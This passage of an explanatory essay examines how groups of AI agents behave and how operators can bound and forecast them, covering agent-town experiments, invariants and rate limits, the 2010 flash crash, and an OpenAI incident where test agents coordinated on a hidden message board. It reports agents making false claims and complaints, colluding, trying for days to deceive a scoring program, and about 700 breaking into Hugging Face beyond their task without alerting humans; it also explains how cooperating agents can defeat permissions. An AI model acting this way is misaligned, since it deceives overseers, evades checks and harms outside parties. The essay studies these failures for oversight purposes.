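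Coded language is hard to tell from ordinary jargon, and these agents invented a great deal of jargon. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, notes that nobody instructed them to coin expressions or rewarded them for it. Baronchelli also worked on the naming-game experiments, in which groups settled on arbitrary words in much the same way. A list of banned words written before deployment can't include words the group hasn't invented yet. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, a Russian account based on the full report, adds that the researchers don't treat shared jargon as proof that the agents meant to hide anything. It puts the share of unintelligible messages, as judged by language models, at 40% in the Gemini town and 30% in the Claude town. La Nación gives higher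 figures, nearly 55% and over 40%, which may be peaks rather than averages.

The second experiment has new weaknesses as evidence about rules. The plan included the shocks for every town, so there was no undisturbed town for comparison. The Grok town died out on day 4, the day of the first shock, but the Grok town in the earlier study had lasted about as long without a shock. La Nación mentions no repeated runs.

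Emergence AI concludes that agents don't follow static rules mechanically and that formally verified safeguards must become a basic layer of autonomous systems. The company has a commercial interest in this area. Barkley says it helps small businesses build AI applications, and La Nación reports that it promotes a method in which an agent must prove mathematically that an action is safe before taking it. The recommendation may still be right, but neither experiment tested it, because the towns differed only in their models and none had such safeguards.

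### Bounds that need no forecast

The failures so far involve rules that agents can break or rules about the wrong thing. A rule fixed in advance need not have either problem. An invariant holds on every trajectory, so relying on it doesn't require predicting which trajectory the system will follow.

For example, the logistic map, x′ = 4x(1 − x), is chaotic, so a forecaster soon loses track of x, but if x starts between 0 and 1, it stays there. When x is in that interval, x(1 − x) is at least 0 and at most ¼, its value at x = ½, so x′ is also between 0 and 1. The same argument applies to every later step.

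This kind of proof shows that a condition holds at the start and that every step the system can take preserves it. The cap on the purchasing agents' budget can be proved this way. The balance B starts above zero, and the payment system accepts an order of price p only if p ≤ B, so the new balance B − p cannot be negative. The proof assumes nothing about the prices agents submit or their reasons for ordering, so it holds even if the agents are chaotic, random or determined to overspend, and it doesn't require understanding the language models inside them.

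*Formal verification* means proving that a program meets a stated condition for every possible input and sequence of events. The budget cap, for example, fails if the payment system checks the balance and deducts the price in separate steps. With a balance of $1,000 and two orders of $600, the four steps can occur in six sequences, and four of these end with a balance of −$200. Ordinary testing may never produce any of those four, but a verification tool checks all six and reports the fault. Ten simultaneous orders have more than two quadrillion possible sequences, which is too many to try one by one, but a single proof can cover them all.

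Akkil and colleagues make a similar distinction between instructions in a prompt and gates in the software that carries out an agent's actions. They cite a 2024 proof by Wolf and others that a suitable prompt can bring out any behaviour a model has some probability of producing, so training alone can't guarantee that the model will follow an instruction. A gate blocks any action that doesn't meet its conditions, whatever the agent has concluded. Their towns already had some gates. For example, the software limited each theft to ten credits and refused payments that exceeded the payer's balance.

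The guarantee is only as reliable as the description of the system. If the multiplier in the logistic map is 4.01 instead of 4, x = 0.5 leads to 1.0025 and then to about −0.01, after which the values fall without limit. Similarly, if employees can order through a second system that doesn't check the budget balance, the company can overspend even though the proof about the first system remains correct.

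### Caps, rate limits and permissions

A spending cap is an invariant on the group's running total, not on the size of any one order, so it corrects the first failure described above.

A rate limit caps how many actions agents can take in a given period. A limit of 100 messages per clock hour still allows 200 within two minutes if agents send 100 just before eleven o'clock and 100 just after. A common alternative gives the group a store of permits that holds at most b and refills at r per minute, with each message using one. The group can then send at most b + rt messages in any t minutes. With b = 10 and r = 2, that is 70 messages in any half hour. If each agent has its own store, the bound grows with the number of agents, and an agent that can start others can raise the bound by starting more.

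Slowing a group down does not always change where it ends up. In Watts's threshold model, agents that have switched on never switch off, so a rate limit on switching would delay a cascade but not change which agents it eventually reached. The delay would give someone more time to intervene.

Permissions limit what each agent may do, but agents acting together can still produce an outcome the permissions were meant to prevent. Suppose one agent may read salary records but can't send email outside the company, and another may send email but can't read the records. If the first writes a summary of the records into a shared file and the second emails that file to someone outside, salary data leaves the company although both agents stayed within their permissions. A stronger invariant would forbid any salary data from leaving. To enforce it, the software has to mark everything an agent writes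 after reading the records, and everything other agents write after reading marked material. The marks can soon cover most of the company's files, including harmless ones.

### What an invariant cannot express

A rule against collusion cannot be written as a condition on a single record of prices. Suppose two sellers' agents both raise a price from $10 to $12. They may have done so because a shared supplier raised its prices, or because each has learned that undercutting the other starts a price war. The record of prices can be identical in both cases. Telling them apart requires comparing that record with another trajectory, to see what one agent would have charged if the other had kept its price at $10.

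The operator can enforce substitute rules. A price ceiling of $11 is an invariant, but it blocks the innocent increase and permits collusion at $10.90. The operator can also enforce a ban on messages between the two agents, but they can still respond to each other's public prices. Emergence World has an example of an enforced rule that worked but did not prevent a false claim. In the mixed town, an agent called Genome tried to pay another agent one credit, and the software refused because Genome's balance was too low. Two seconds later, Genome announced that it had sent the credit. The ledger stayed correct, but nothing checked whether agents' statements were true.

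Invariants also specify only what must never happen, so a town whose agents do nothing would satisfy all the prohibitions on theft, violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini town nearly satisfied them, with two crimes in total, but all its agents died.

Nitta told La Nación that mathematics can't be faked, because one either proves something or doesn't. That is true of a correctly checked proof, but people choose what to prove, and they can leave out the harm that matters. Requiring a proof before every action also means refusing some harmless actions, because no procedure can answer every question about what a program will do.

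### Rules that adapt to behaviour

An adaptive rule changes with what the operator observes, as when a stock exchange halts trading after a sharp fall. It can respond to situations its author did not foresee. It also becomes part of the system, which creates a new feedback loop.

Suppose a shared database works best at 100 requests a second. A company limits its agents to 90, because employees make another 10. One morning the employees' use rises to 20. Under a static limit, the load stays at 110. An adaptive rule could instead lower the agents' limit every minute by g times the measured excess, and raise it when the load is too low. If e(t) is the excess in minute t and the agents always use their full allowance, then

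e(t+1) = e(t) − g e(t)

with up-to-date measurements, and

e(t+1) = e(t) − g e(t−1)

if the measurements are a minute old. For g = 1.2 the load develops as follows:

| Minute | Up-to-date measurements | One-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| 1 | 98.0 | 110.0 |
| 2 | 100.4 | 98.0 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 86.0 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 88.4 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 105.2 |
| 6 | 100.0 | 119.1 |
| 7 | 100.0 | 112.9 |
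| 8 | 100.0 | 89.9 |
| 9 | 100.0 | 74.5 |

The same rule settles the load within minutes when measurements are up to date and produces growing swings when they are delayed. With up-to-date measurements, the load settles for any g between 0 and 2, but with the delay g must be below 1. A gentler rule is therefore safer, as it was for the programs choosing between two servers, but it leaves the database overloaded for longer. Slower correction can matter when a group fails quickly. In the Grok town, all the agents died before a weekly review would have taken place.

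Agents can also respond to the rule itself. If each agent's allowance next month depends on how much it uses this month, an agent has a reason to use up what it doesn't need. A rule triggered by complaints encourages false ones, and an agent in the Gemini town filed a complaint that contained a false statement about thefts.

Automatic monitoring also makes errors. In the Gemini, Grok and mixed towns, the classifier flagged 52 statements as deceptive. Checks against the records confirmed that 21 were deceptive, found that 14 were not, and could not settle the other 17. Some of the 14 were truthful reports of theft or arson, so a rule that suspended every flagged agent would have punished agents for reporting crimes.

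Agents in Emergence World could change some rules themselves by passing a proposal with 70% approval. The Gemini town added 12 articles to its constitution while the number of crimes kept rising. This was one run, but it illustrates that revising rules doesn't restrain agents unless something enforces the new rules.

An operator can set fixed bounds on an adaptive rule. In the database example, the software could let the agents' limit vary only between 70 and 90. The delayed rule would still overshoot, but the load would stay between 90 and 110 as long as the employees' use stayed at 20.

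## Failures in working systems

On 6 May 2010, US stock indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Many of the traders in this event, known as the *flash crash*, were programs reacting to one another. The programs followed much simpler rules than language models do, but the futures exchange recorded every trade to the second, so investigators could trace how a disturbance grew among automated agents in a working system.

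### One large sale

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), a report by the staffs of the American futures and stock market regulators, starts with the market for E-Minis, futures contracts worth about $55,000 each whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. News about European government debt had already made buyers cautious. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

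| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000; the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
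| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy cover fewer than 1,050 contracts; the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold large positions for long. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they mostly passed the same contracts back and forth.

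The fund's program had a fixed target of selling 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This works if heavy trading means there are many buyers. That afternoon, the back-and-forth trading raised the volume without adding buyers, so the program sold faster.

A small calculation shows how such a rule can make sales grow without limit. Suppose that other trading accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. If the program sells s contracts in one minute, it sells 0.09 × (10,000 + ms) in the next. Its sales settle at about 990 a minute with m = 1, about 1,640 with m = 5, and 9,000 with m = 10. Above m = 11.1, they keep rising every minute. The numbers are invented, but the threshold is the same kind as the one for the purchasing agents.

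*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) studied four days of E-Mini trades by more than 15,000 accounts, 16 of which it classed as high-frequency traders. These and the slower intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The relation between price changes and the high-frequency traders' holdings was the same during the crash as on the three days before. These traders seem to have traded as usual in a market with almost no buyers left. Testing any one of their programs on an ordinary day would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

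### The dispute over the trigger

Officials identified the seller as the fund company Waddell & Reed. CME Group, which operates the exchange, objected that the company accounted for less than 5% of sales during the period in question. Kirilenko and colleagues found that trading that day was more than double the usual 2.4 million contracts, which puts the company's share of the whole day's trading below 2%.

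But share of total trading is a poor measure of the fund's selling when so much of that trading consists of the same contracts being resold. It is better to compare the fund's sales with the trades of investors who meant to keep what they bought or stay out of what they sold. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold over 80,000 contracts net and the buyers bought about 50,000, a gap of about 30,000. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in those 13 minutes, more than the gap.

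The program then sold the remaining 40,000 or so contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. The sale was therefore not enough to cause a crash without a shortage of buyers.

Accounts differ on what the program did. As Kirilenko and colleagues relate, the data company Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders that would execute at once against existing offers, but Menkveld and Yueshen (2016) found that half its orders were market orders, which do. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing. Bart Chilton, a member of the futures commission, had concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". His conclusion fits the evidence better than any single trigger,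 because each proposed cause also occurred on days without a crash.

### Pauses that helped and pauses that hurt

The exchange had foreseen one kind of chain reaction. Many investors leave *stop orders*, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds if these orders were about to move the E-Mini by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6%. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the price at which trading resumed.

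CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The timing and the mechanism both support this, but nobody can know whether the fall would have ended within seconds anyway.

The fall spread to the share market as traders bought cheap E-Minis and sold the matching shares. There, pauses made it worse. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move, and many of these systems paused at about 2:45. Some firms resumed at worse prices and others withdrew, but orders to sell kept arriving. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. A few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only quotes left were placeholders that dealers post to meet a formal obligation. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

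The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers at the same time, whereas the firms' separate pauses removed mainly buyers. Each firm had a sensible rule for protecting itself, but the harm came from many firms applying similar rules at once.

The market-wide *circuit breakers*, rules that halt all trading after a large fall, did not trigger because the first required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which was down about 9% at its lowest. Regulators soon added breakers for individual shares in the S&P 500. They later replaced these with price limits based on each share's recent average price, and lowered the first market-wide threshold to 7%.

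### Errors in teams of agents

A circuit breaker can halt trading because a falling price is easy to measure. But a wrong report from a team of language-model agents may look just like a right one, so errors can pass from agent to agent unnoticed.

If a job takes 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of an error that spoils the result, it succeeds about 37% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the committees' 100 messages. If a second agent checks every step, and the team always corrects the errors it finds, the result changes a good deal:

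| Share of errors the checker finds | Chance that the job succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |

A checker built on the same model may miss the same errors as the first agent, in which case it belongs nearer the top of the table. Voting is weakened in the same way when agents copy each other. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. If two of them copy the first, all three agree, but the vote is right only 90% of the time.

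The 37% figure also assumes that errors are spread evenly over jobs. Suppose instead that one job in a hundred begins with a misunderstanding that ruins all its steps, and the other 99 go perfectly. Then 99% of steps still succeed, but 99% of jobs do too. A forecaster therefore needs to know how errors cluster as well as how often they occur.

Mert Cemri and colleagues provided a widely used classification of what goes wrong in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They drew it up from about 150 records of agent teams at work and applied it to more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks, with a language model doing most of the labelling. It has 14 types of failure in three groups:

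- System design: for example, an agent ignores its role, repeats steps, loses earlier conversation or doesn't recognise when the task is finished.
- Misalignment between agents: for example, an agent withholds information, ignores what another has told it or fails to ask when something is unclear.
- Checking: the team stops too early, doesn't check its result, or checks it wrongly.

Human annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a label shows only that an error occurred, not how far it spread or whether the task would have succeeded without it. Some errors classed as misalignment between agents can also occur in a system with only one agent, such as failing to ask the user for clarification.

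Anthropic describes failures it saw while developing its research system, a commercial product. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, and subagents distracted one another with updates. On one task, a subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give each subagent a clearer objective and boundary. This helps prevent duplicated work, but if the lead agent's objective is mistaken, clearer instructions would also convey the mistake to the subagents more accurately.

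### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how separate tests turned into a joint project.

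OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a practice program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July they began leaving messages for one another on an improvised board.

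Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Contagion explains only part of the increase from 76 to 1,200 agents, because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of these found the board when it was already busy.

The board gave the agents a memory that outlasted any one of them. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent became a coordinator and, in its active periods, sent about 10% of all assignments. Of 30 agents that investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

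New habits also spread by imitation, but not always. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox for itself and announced it, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently. Its mailbox received messages, and some hours later a third agent examined a similar one and copied the arrangement. It is unclear why the second attempt caught on. It may have been luck, as in the naming game, but the board had also become crowded by then, which made mailboxes more useful.

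### How 700 agents joined the attack

The agents soon worked out how to produce passing answers. But after reading the paper on the benchmark, they believed they couldn't use them, because the scoring program would read their records and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them then worked for days on ways to deceive the program. Some turned to Hugging Face to try to find out how the program worked.

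According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scoring program did not read the records, so the agents could have just submitted their answers. Much of the collective effort rested on a false belief that hundreds of agents shared. Having more agents did not correct the error, because they had mostly read the same paper or one another's messages.

Early on 11 July, one agent reported a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and another confirmed it on the board. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%, and about 700 joined in all. A single post that every agent could read had offered something nearly all of them wanted. The jump resembles the cascades in threshold models, but those spread because agents respond to how many others have already switched.

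The agents' reasoning suggests that the post mattered more than other agents' example. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned learning about the scoring program, while 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Imitation still played a part. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack.

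In rare cases, the agents restrained one another. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. It dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

These findings about motives are less certain than the counts of agents and messages. The investigators had six days and far too many records to read, so they relied on analysis agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The analysis agents might therefore have shared the blind spots of the agents they were checking. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading, and they made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. The investigators did not have time to inspect the labels for the 100 agents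 in detail.

### Warnings and what ended the attack

Researchers had foreseen this kind of event in general terms. Hammond and colleagues, for example, named collusion among AI agents as a risk in 2025. But naming a risk is different from forecasting its likelihood or size, and apparently no one had publicly forecast that hundreds of agents in a test would organise themselves and attack an outside company. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident" and described what was surprising about it.

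Agents in training at OpenAI had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, and on 4 July their heavy traffic caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some of its evaluations and moved to a fresh system, which erased the messages but did not remove the agents' reasons for writing them. It allowed experiments to restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

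The attack ended without a safeguard comparable to the five-second trading pause. Many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down, but they don't know which. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and heard that they no longer worked.

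OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The agents in the test ran under reduced safeguards, so the incident can't confirm this. Guardrails that can detect an unsafe act by one agent also might not detect that 1,200 agents have begun to work together.

### Events that happen only once

The records of both events show amplification. A selling program responded to trading that its own sales had helped to set off, and one agent's discovery redirected the work of hundreds. The records don't prove that either event depended sensitively on its initial conditions, because that would require rerunning the event from almost the same start, which is impossible.

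The closest thing to a second run of the flash crash is an earlier sale by the same fund company. The company took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in that sale, using a mix of manual trading and programs that accounted for price and time. Because it used a different selling method on a different day, the comparison shows at most that the method and the state of the market mattered.

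The message board came back after the restart. Agents had been leaving messages for one another in June, and they began again within about a day of the restart. On 8 July, the founder of the main board didn't know that others had already set up a smaller one. This suggests that some form of communication was likely under those conditions and did not depend on a small accident. However, the repeats were not independent, since the models shared much of their training. It is much less clear whether an attack on Hugging Face was equally likely. The attack followed from a few particular discoveries, although many agents were searching and another agent might have made them later.

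Regulators can't rerun the stock market of 6 May 2010, but OpenAI could repeat the evaluation many times in a sealed simulation with the same models and impossible tasks. It could then count how often a board forms and record what the agents do with it.

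## Forecasting the behaviour of deployed agents

Since the 1990s, weather services have dealt with sensitive dependence by running each forecast many times, in a set called an *ensemble*. They start each run from a slightly different estimate of the atmosphere's state, varying it by roughly the possible error in their measurements. If it rains in 15 of 50 runs, they forecast a 30% chance of rain. When new measurements arrive, they correct the estimate and run the ensemble again.

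### An ensemble of agent runs

For agents, the runs can differ in the wording of the task, the order in which messages arrive, or the notes in shared files. These differences should be as large as the forecaster's uncertainty about the real deployment. If the starting conditions are too similar, the runs will mostly agree, and the forecast will look more certain than it is. Each run also needs fresh random draws, because groups of agents can diverge even from identical starting conditions.

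New observations can improve the forecast. In the earlier example, the purchasing agents ran out of money early in 130 of 1,000 simulated months. Suppose the balance was below $50,000 on the tenth day in 200 of the 1,000 months, and the agents ran out early in 110 of those 200. If the real balance is below $50,000 on the tenth day, the forecast probability of running out early rises from 13% to 55%. Otherwise, it falls to 2.5%, because the agents ran out early in only 20 of the other 800 months.

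Unlike a weather service, which never knows the exact state of the atmosphere, an operator can copy every message and file and start new runs from the copy. But the copy can't include anything outside the system, such as the websites the agents read and the customers they write to.

The operator can also check whether the ensemble varies enough. If a simulation is realistic, the real outcome should look like one more run. With 19 runs, real spending should be lower than in all of them one time in 20, and higher than in all of them equally often. Over 40 months, it should fall outside the simulated range about four times. If it does so 15 times, the simulated months are too similar or wrong in some other way.

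### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a company runs its agents 100 times and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, provided that the runs are independent. This chance is 5% when p is 2.95%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the test cannot rule out a rate of about 3%. For n clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/n:

| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures in 10,000 deployments at that rate |
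|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But it may also be higher than the table suggests if the runs are not independent. If the company tried ten tasks ten times each, and the task alone decides whether the agents fail, it has in effect run only ten trials, and ten trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 26%.

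In testing for a collective failure, one trial is a run of the whole group, so the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board together count as one trial. Thirty thousand clean trials of a group that size would take 36 million agent runs.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test without failures can still show how close the system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated for each test prompt the probability p that a model gives an unwanted answer, even if it gave none in the test. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest p, so they predicted how the highest p grows with the number of prompts.

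They converted each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). At high scores, the share of prompts above a given score often falls exponentially. The score that only one prompt in n exceeds then rises in a straight line with ln n. They fitted this line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extended it to larger n. In terms of p, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose that tests give the first two rows below. The factor is then ¾, because the exponent changes from −8 to −6, and the other rows follow:

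| Number of prompts | Highest probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this extrapolation on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of eliciting the instructions with any prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extrapolation.

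Those tests mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

The researchers also generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no prompt in the test sample had made that choice the more likely one, which is when developers most need a forecast.

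The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests and used the same kinds of prompt. Real users change what they ask, and attackers adapt to what works. Applying the method to a group would also take a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues could often read a probability directly from the model's token scores, but nobody can do this for an outcome that depends on hundreds of messages, so a forecaster would have to run the group many times from every starting situation.

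### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has compared forecasts made before a model's release with the model's behaviour afterwards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. This method resembles an ensemble forecast that starts from observed states. Another model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after the release, in real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

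For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates of misbehaviour, although they had updated their method after the model's release. Across three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so the previous model's rates would probably have correlated well too.

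The assumption that nothing will change is a harder baseline for the simulation to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a smaller error than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better overall on the measure chosen in advance. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The simulation was therefore most useful when a new model behaved differently from the old one, but a developer does not know beforehand whether it will.

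The largest error was in predicting the rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. The large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

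This is a developer's study of its own models, and the main results concern single replies to people. In early trials, simulating several turns did not improve the estimates. It may do so for agents that talk to one another, since the committees described earlier diverged over many rounds.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict misbehaviour even earlier, from the data used to train a model further. It covers 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Without running the model, its forecaster did well above chance at predicting which failures would become more common. The authors still consider the field to be in its infancy.

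### Predicting which team will do better

Everyday performance is easier to study than rare misbehaviour because successes and failures are both common. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents completed tasks in 260 combinations of model, design and task set. The six task sets included financial analysis, web research and software repair. The designs were a single agent and four kinds of team, all with matched computing budgets.

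Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than one agent at financial analysis, where several agents can research different parts of a question at once. At a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, independent agents did 70% worse. The averages over all six task sets hide these differences:

| Design | Average success | Failure rate relative to one agent | "Error amplification" |
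|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, answers joined together | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column follows from the second. The last column is an estimate, from the run records, of how much extra work errors cause inside a team. It does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Once they took other factors into account, error amplification by itself had no clear effect on success.

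They then fitted a formula to predict success. A common measure of such forecasts is

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the forecast) ÷ (variance of the outcomes)

The formula scored 0.373 on combinations not used to fit it, on a scale where always predicting the average scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. A simpler version, which used only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, scored 0.360, so detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated added almost nothing to the formula's accuracy.

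The formula was much better at choosing a design. It identified the best of the five for 87% of the held-back combinations, compared with 54% for a rule based on the model's ability and 20% for guessing. Ranking is easier because a hard task lowers the success of every design. But the held-back combinations came from the same six task sets, and predicting success rates on a new set was difficult. Two of the sets also had only 20 tasks per combination, so their success rates were uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

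A simpler rule held up better under statistical checks. Extra agents brought little or no benefit when a single agent already succeeded at more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule fitted 94% of cases on the two task sets for software repair and command-line work. With today's stronger models, more tasks will lie above that threshold, but the threshold itself may change.

### How well anyone can predict a cascade

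Online posts provide far more data than teams of agents. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used 852 million tweets from February 2015 to try to predict how often Twitter users would retweet a link, based only on what was known before it was posted. Their best model reached an R² of 0.48 on the tweets they had the most information about. The average number of retweets a user had previously received predicted almost as well by itself, while information about the content alone gave an R² below 0.05.

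The other half of the variation could come from missing information or from chance. To separate the two, the researchers simulated cascades on a network of 7 million users with a few very popular accounts. Each post had a contagiousness R₀, the average number of new people who share it because of one person who has. They repeated each combination of starting user and R₀ 1,000 times, which showed how much the size varied by chance alone. They then calculated the best possible R² for forecasters with different knowledge:

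| Posts | Forecaster's knowledge of R₀ | Best possible R² |
|---|---|---|
| All the same, R₀ between 0.2 and 0.3 | Exact | 0.93 |
| R₀ averages 0.2 and varies by 15% | Exact | 0.60 |
| All the same, R₀ = 0.3 | Typical error of 20% | 0.8 |
| All the same, R₀ = 0.3 | Typical error of 30% | Below 0.6 |

Variation between posts lowers the best possible score even when the forecaster knows each post's R₀. This is probably because it adds some highly contagious posts, whose cascades can be very large and vary greatly between repetitions. Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limit is probably close to the 0.48 they achieved with real tweets. The simulation makes this plausible, but that score came from the best model they tried, and a better one may exist.

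Predictions can score similarly for a different reason. Ormerod and Evans (2011), in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, studied simulated cascades in threshold models like Watts's. Features known in advance explained 32% of the variation in cascade size on random networks and 46% on networks with hubs. Chance plays no part in how cascades unfold in Watts's model, so better information could in principle remove most of the remaining error, which it could not do for the simulated Twitter cascades.

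Martin and colleagues excluded forecasts that use the first part of a cascade to predict the rest, though they note that these generally do much better. An operator of AI agents has no reason to exclude them. The accurate forecasts based on measurements of single agents also involved an easier task, because they mainly predicted the average size of many cascades.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

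Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, describe how to use observations when no good model exists. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. The paper discusses lakes, the climate, financial markets and epileptic seizures as possible examples.

The purchasing agents show how this works. In a group of n agents, every dollar of orders brought forward one day leads the others to bring forward g = 0.1(n − 1) dollars the next. Suppose that unrelated events also cause some early orders each day, with a variance of σ². If x is the day's total of early orders, then

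x(t+1) = g x(t) + new early orders

The variance of x settles at σ²/(1 − g²), and the correlation between one day's total and the next (the *autocorrelation*) is g. Both rise as the group approaches the threshold of eleven agents:

| Agents | Autocorrelation g | Variance of x | Days until half a disturbance is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.2σ² | 0.8 |
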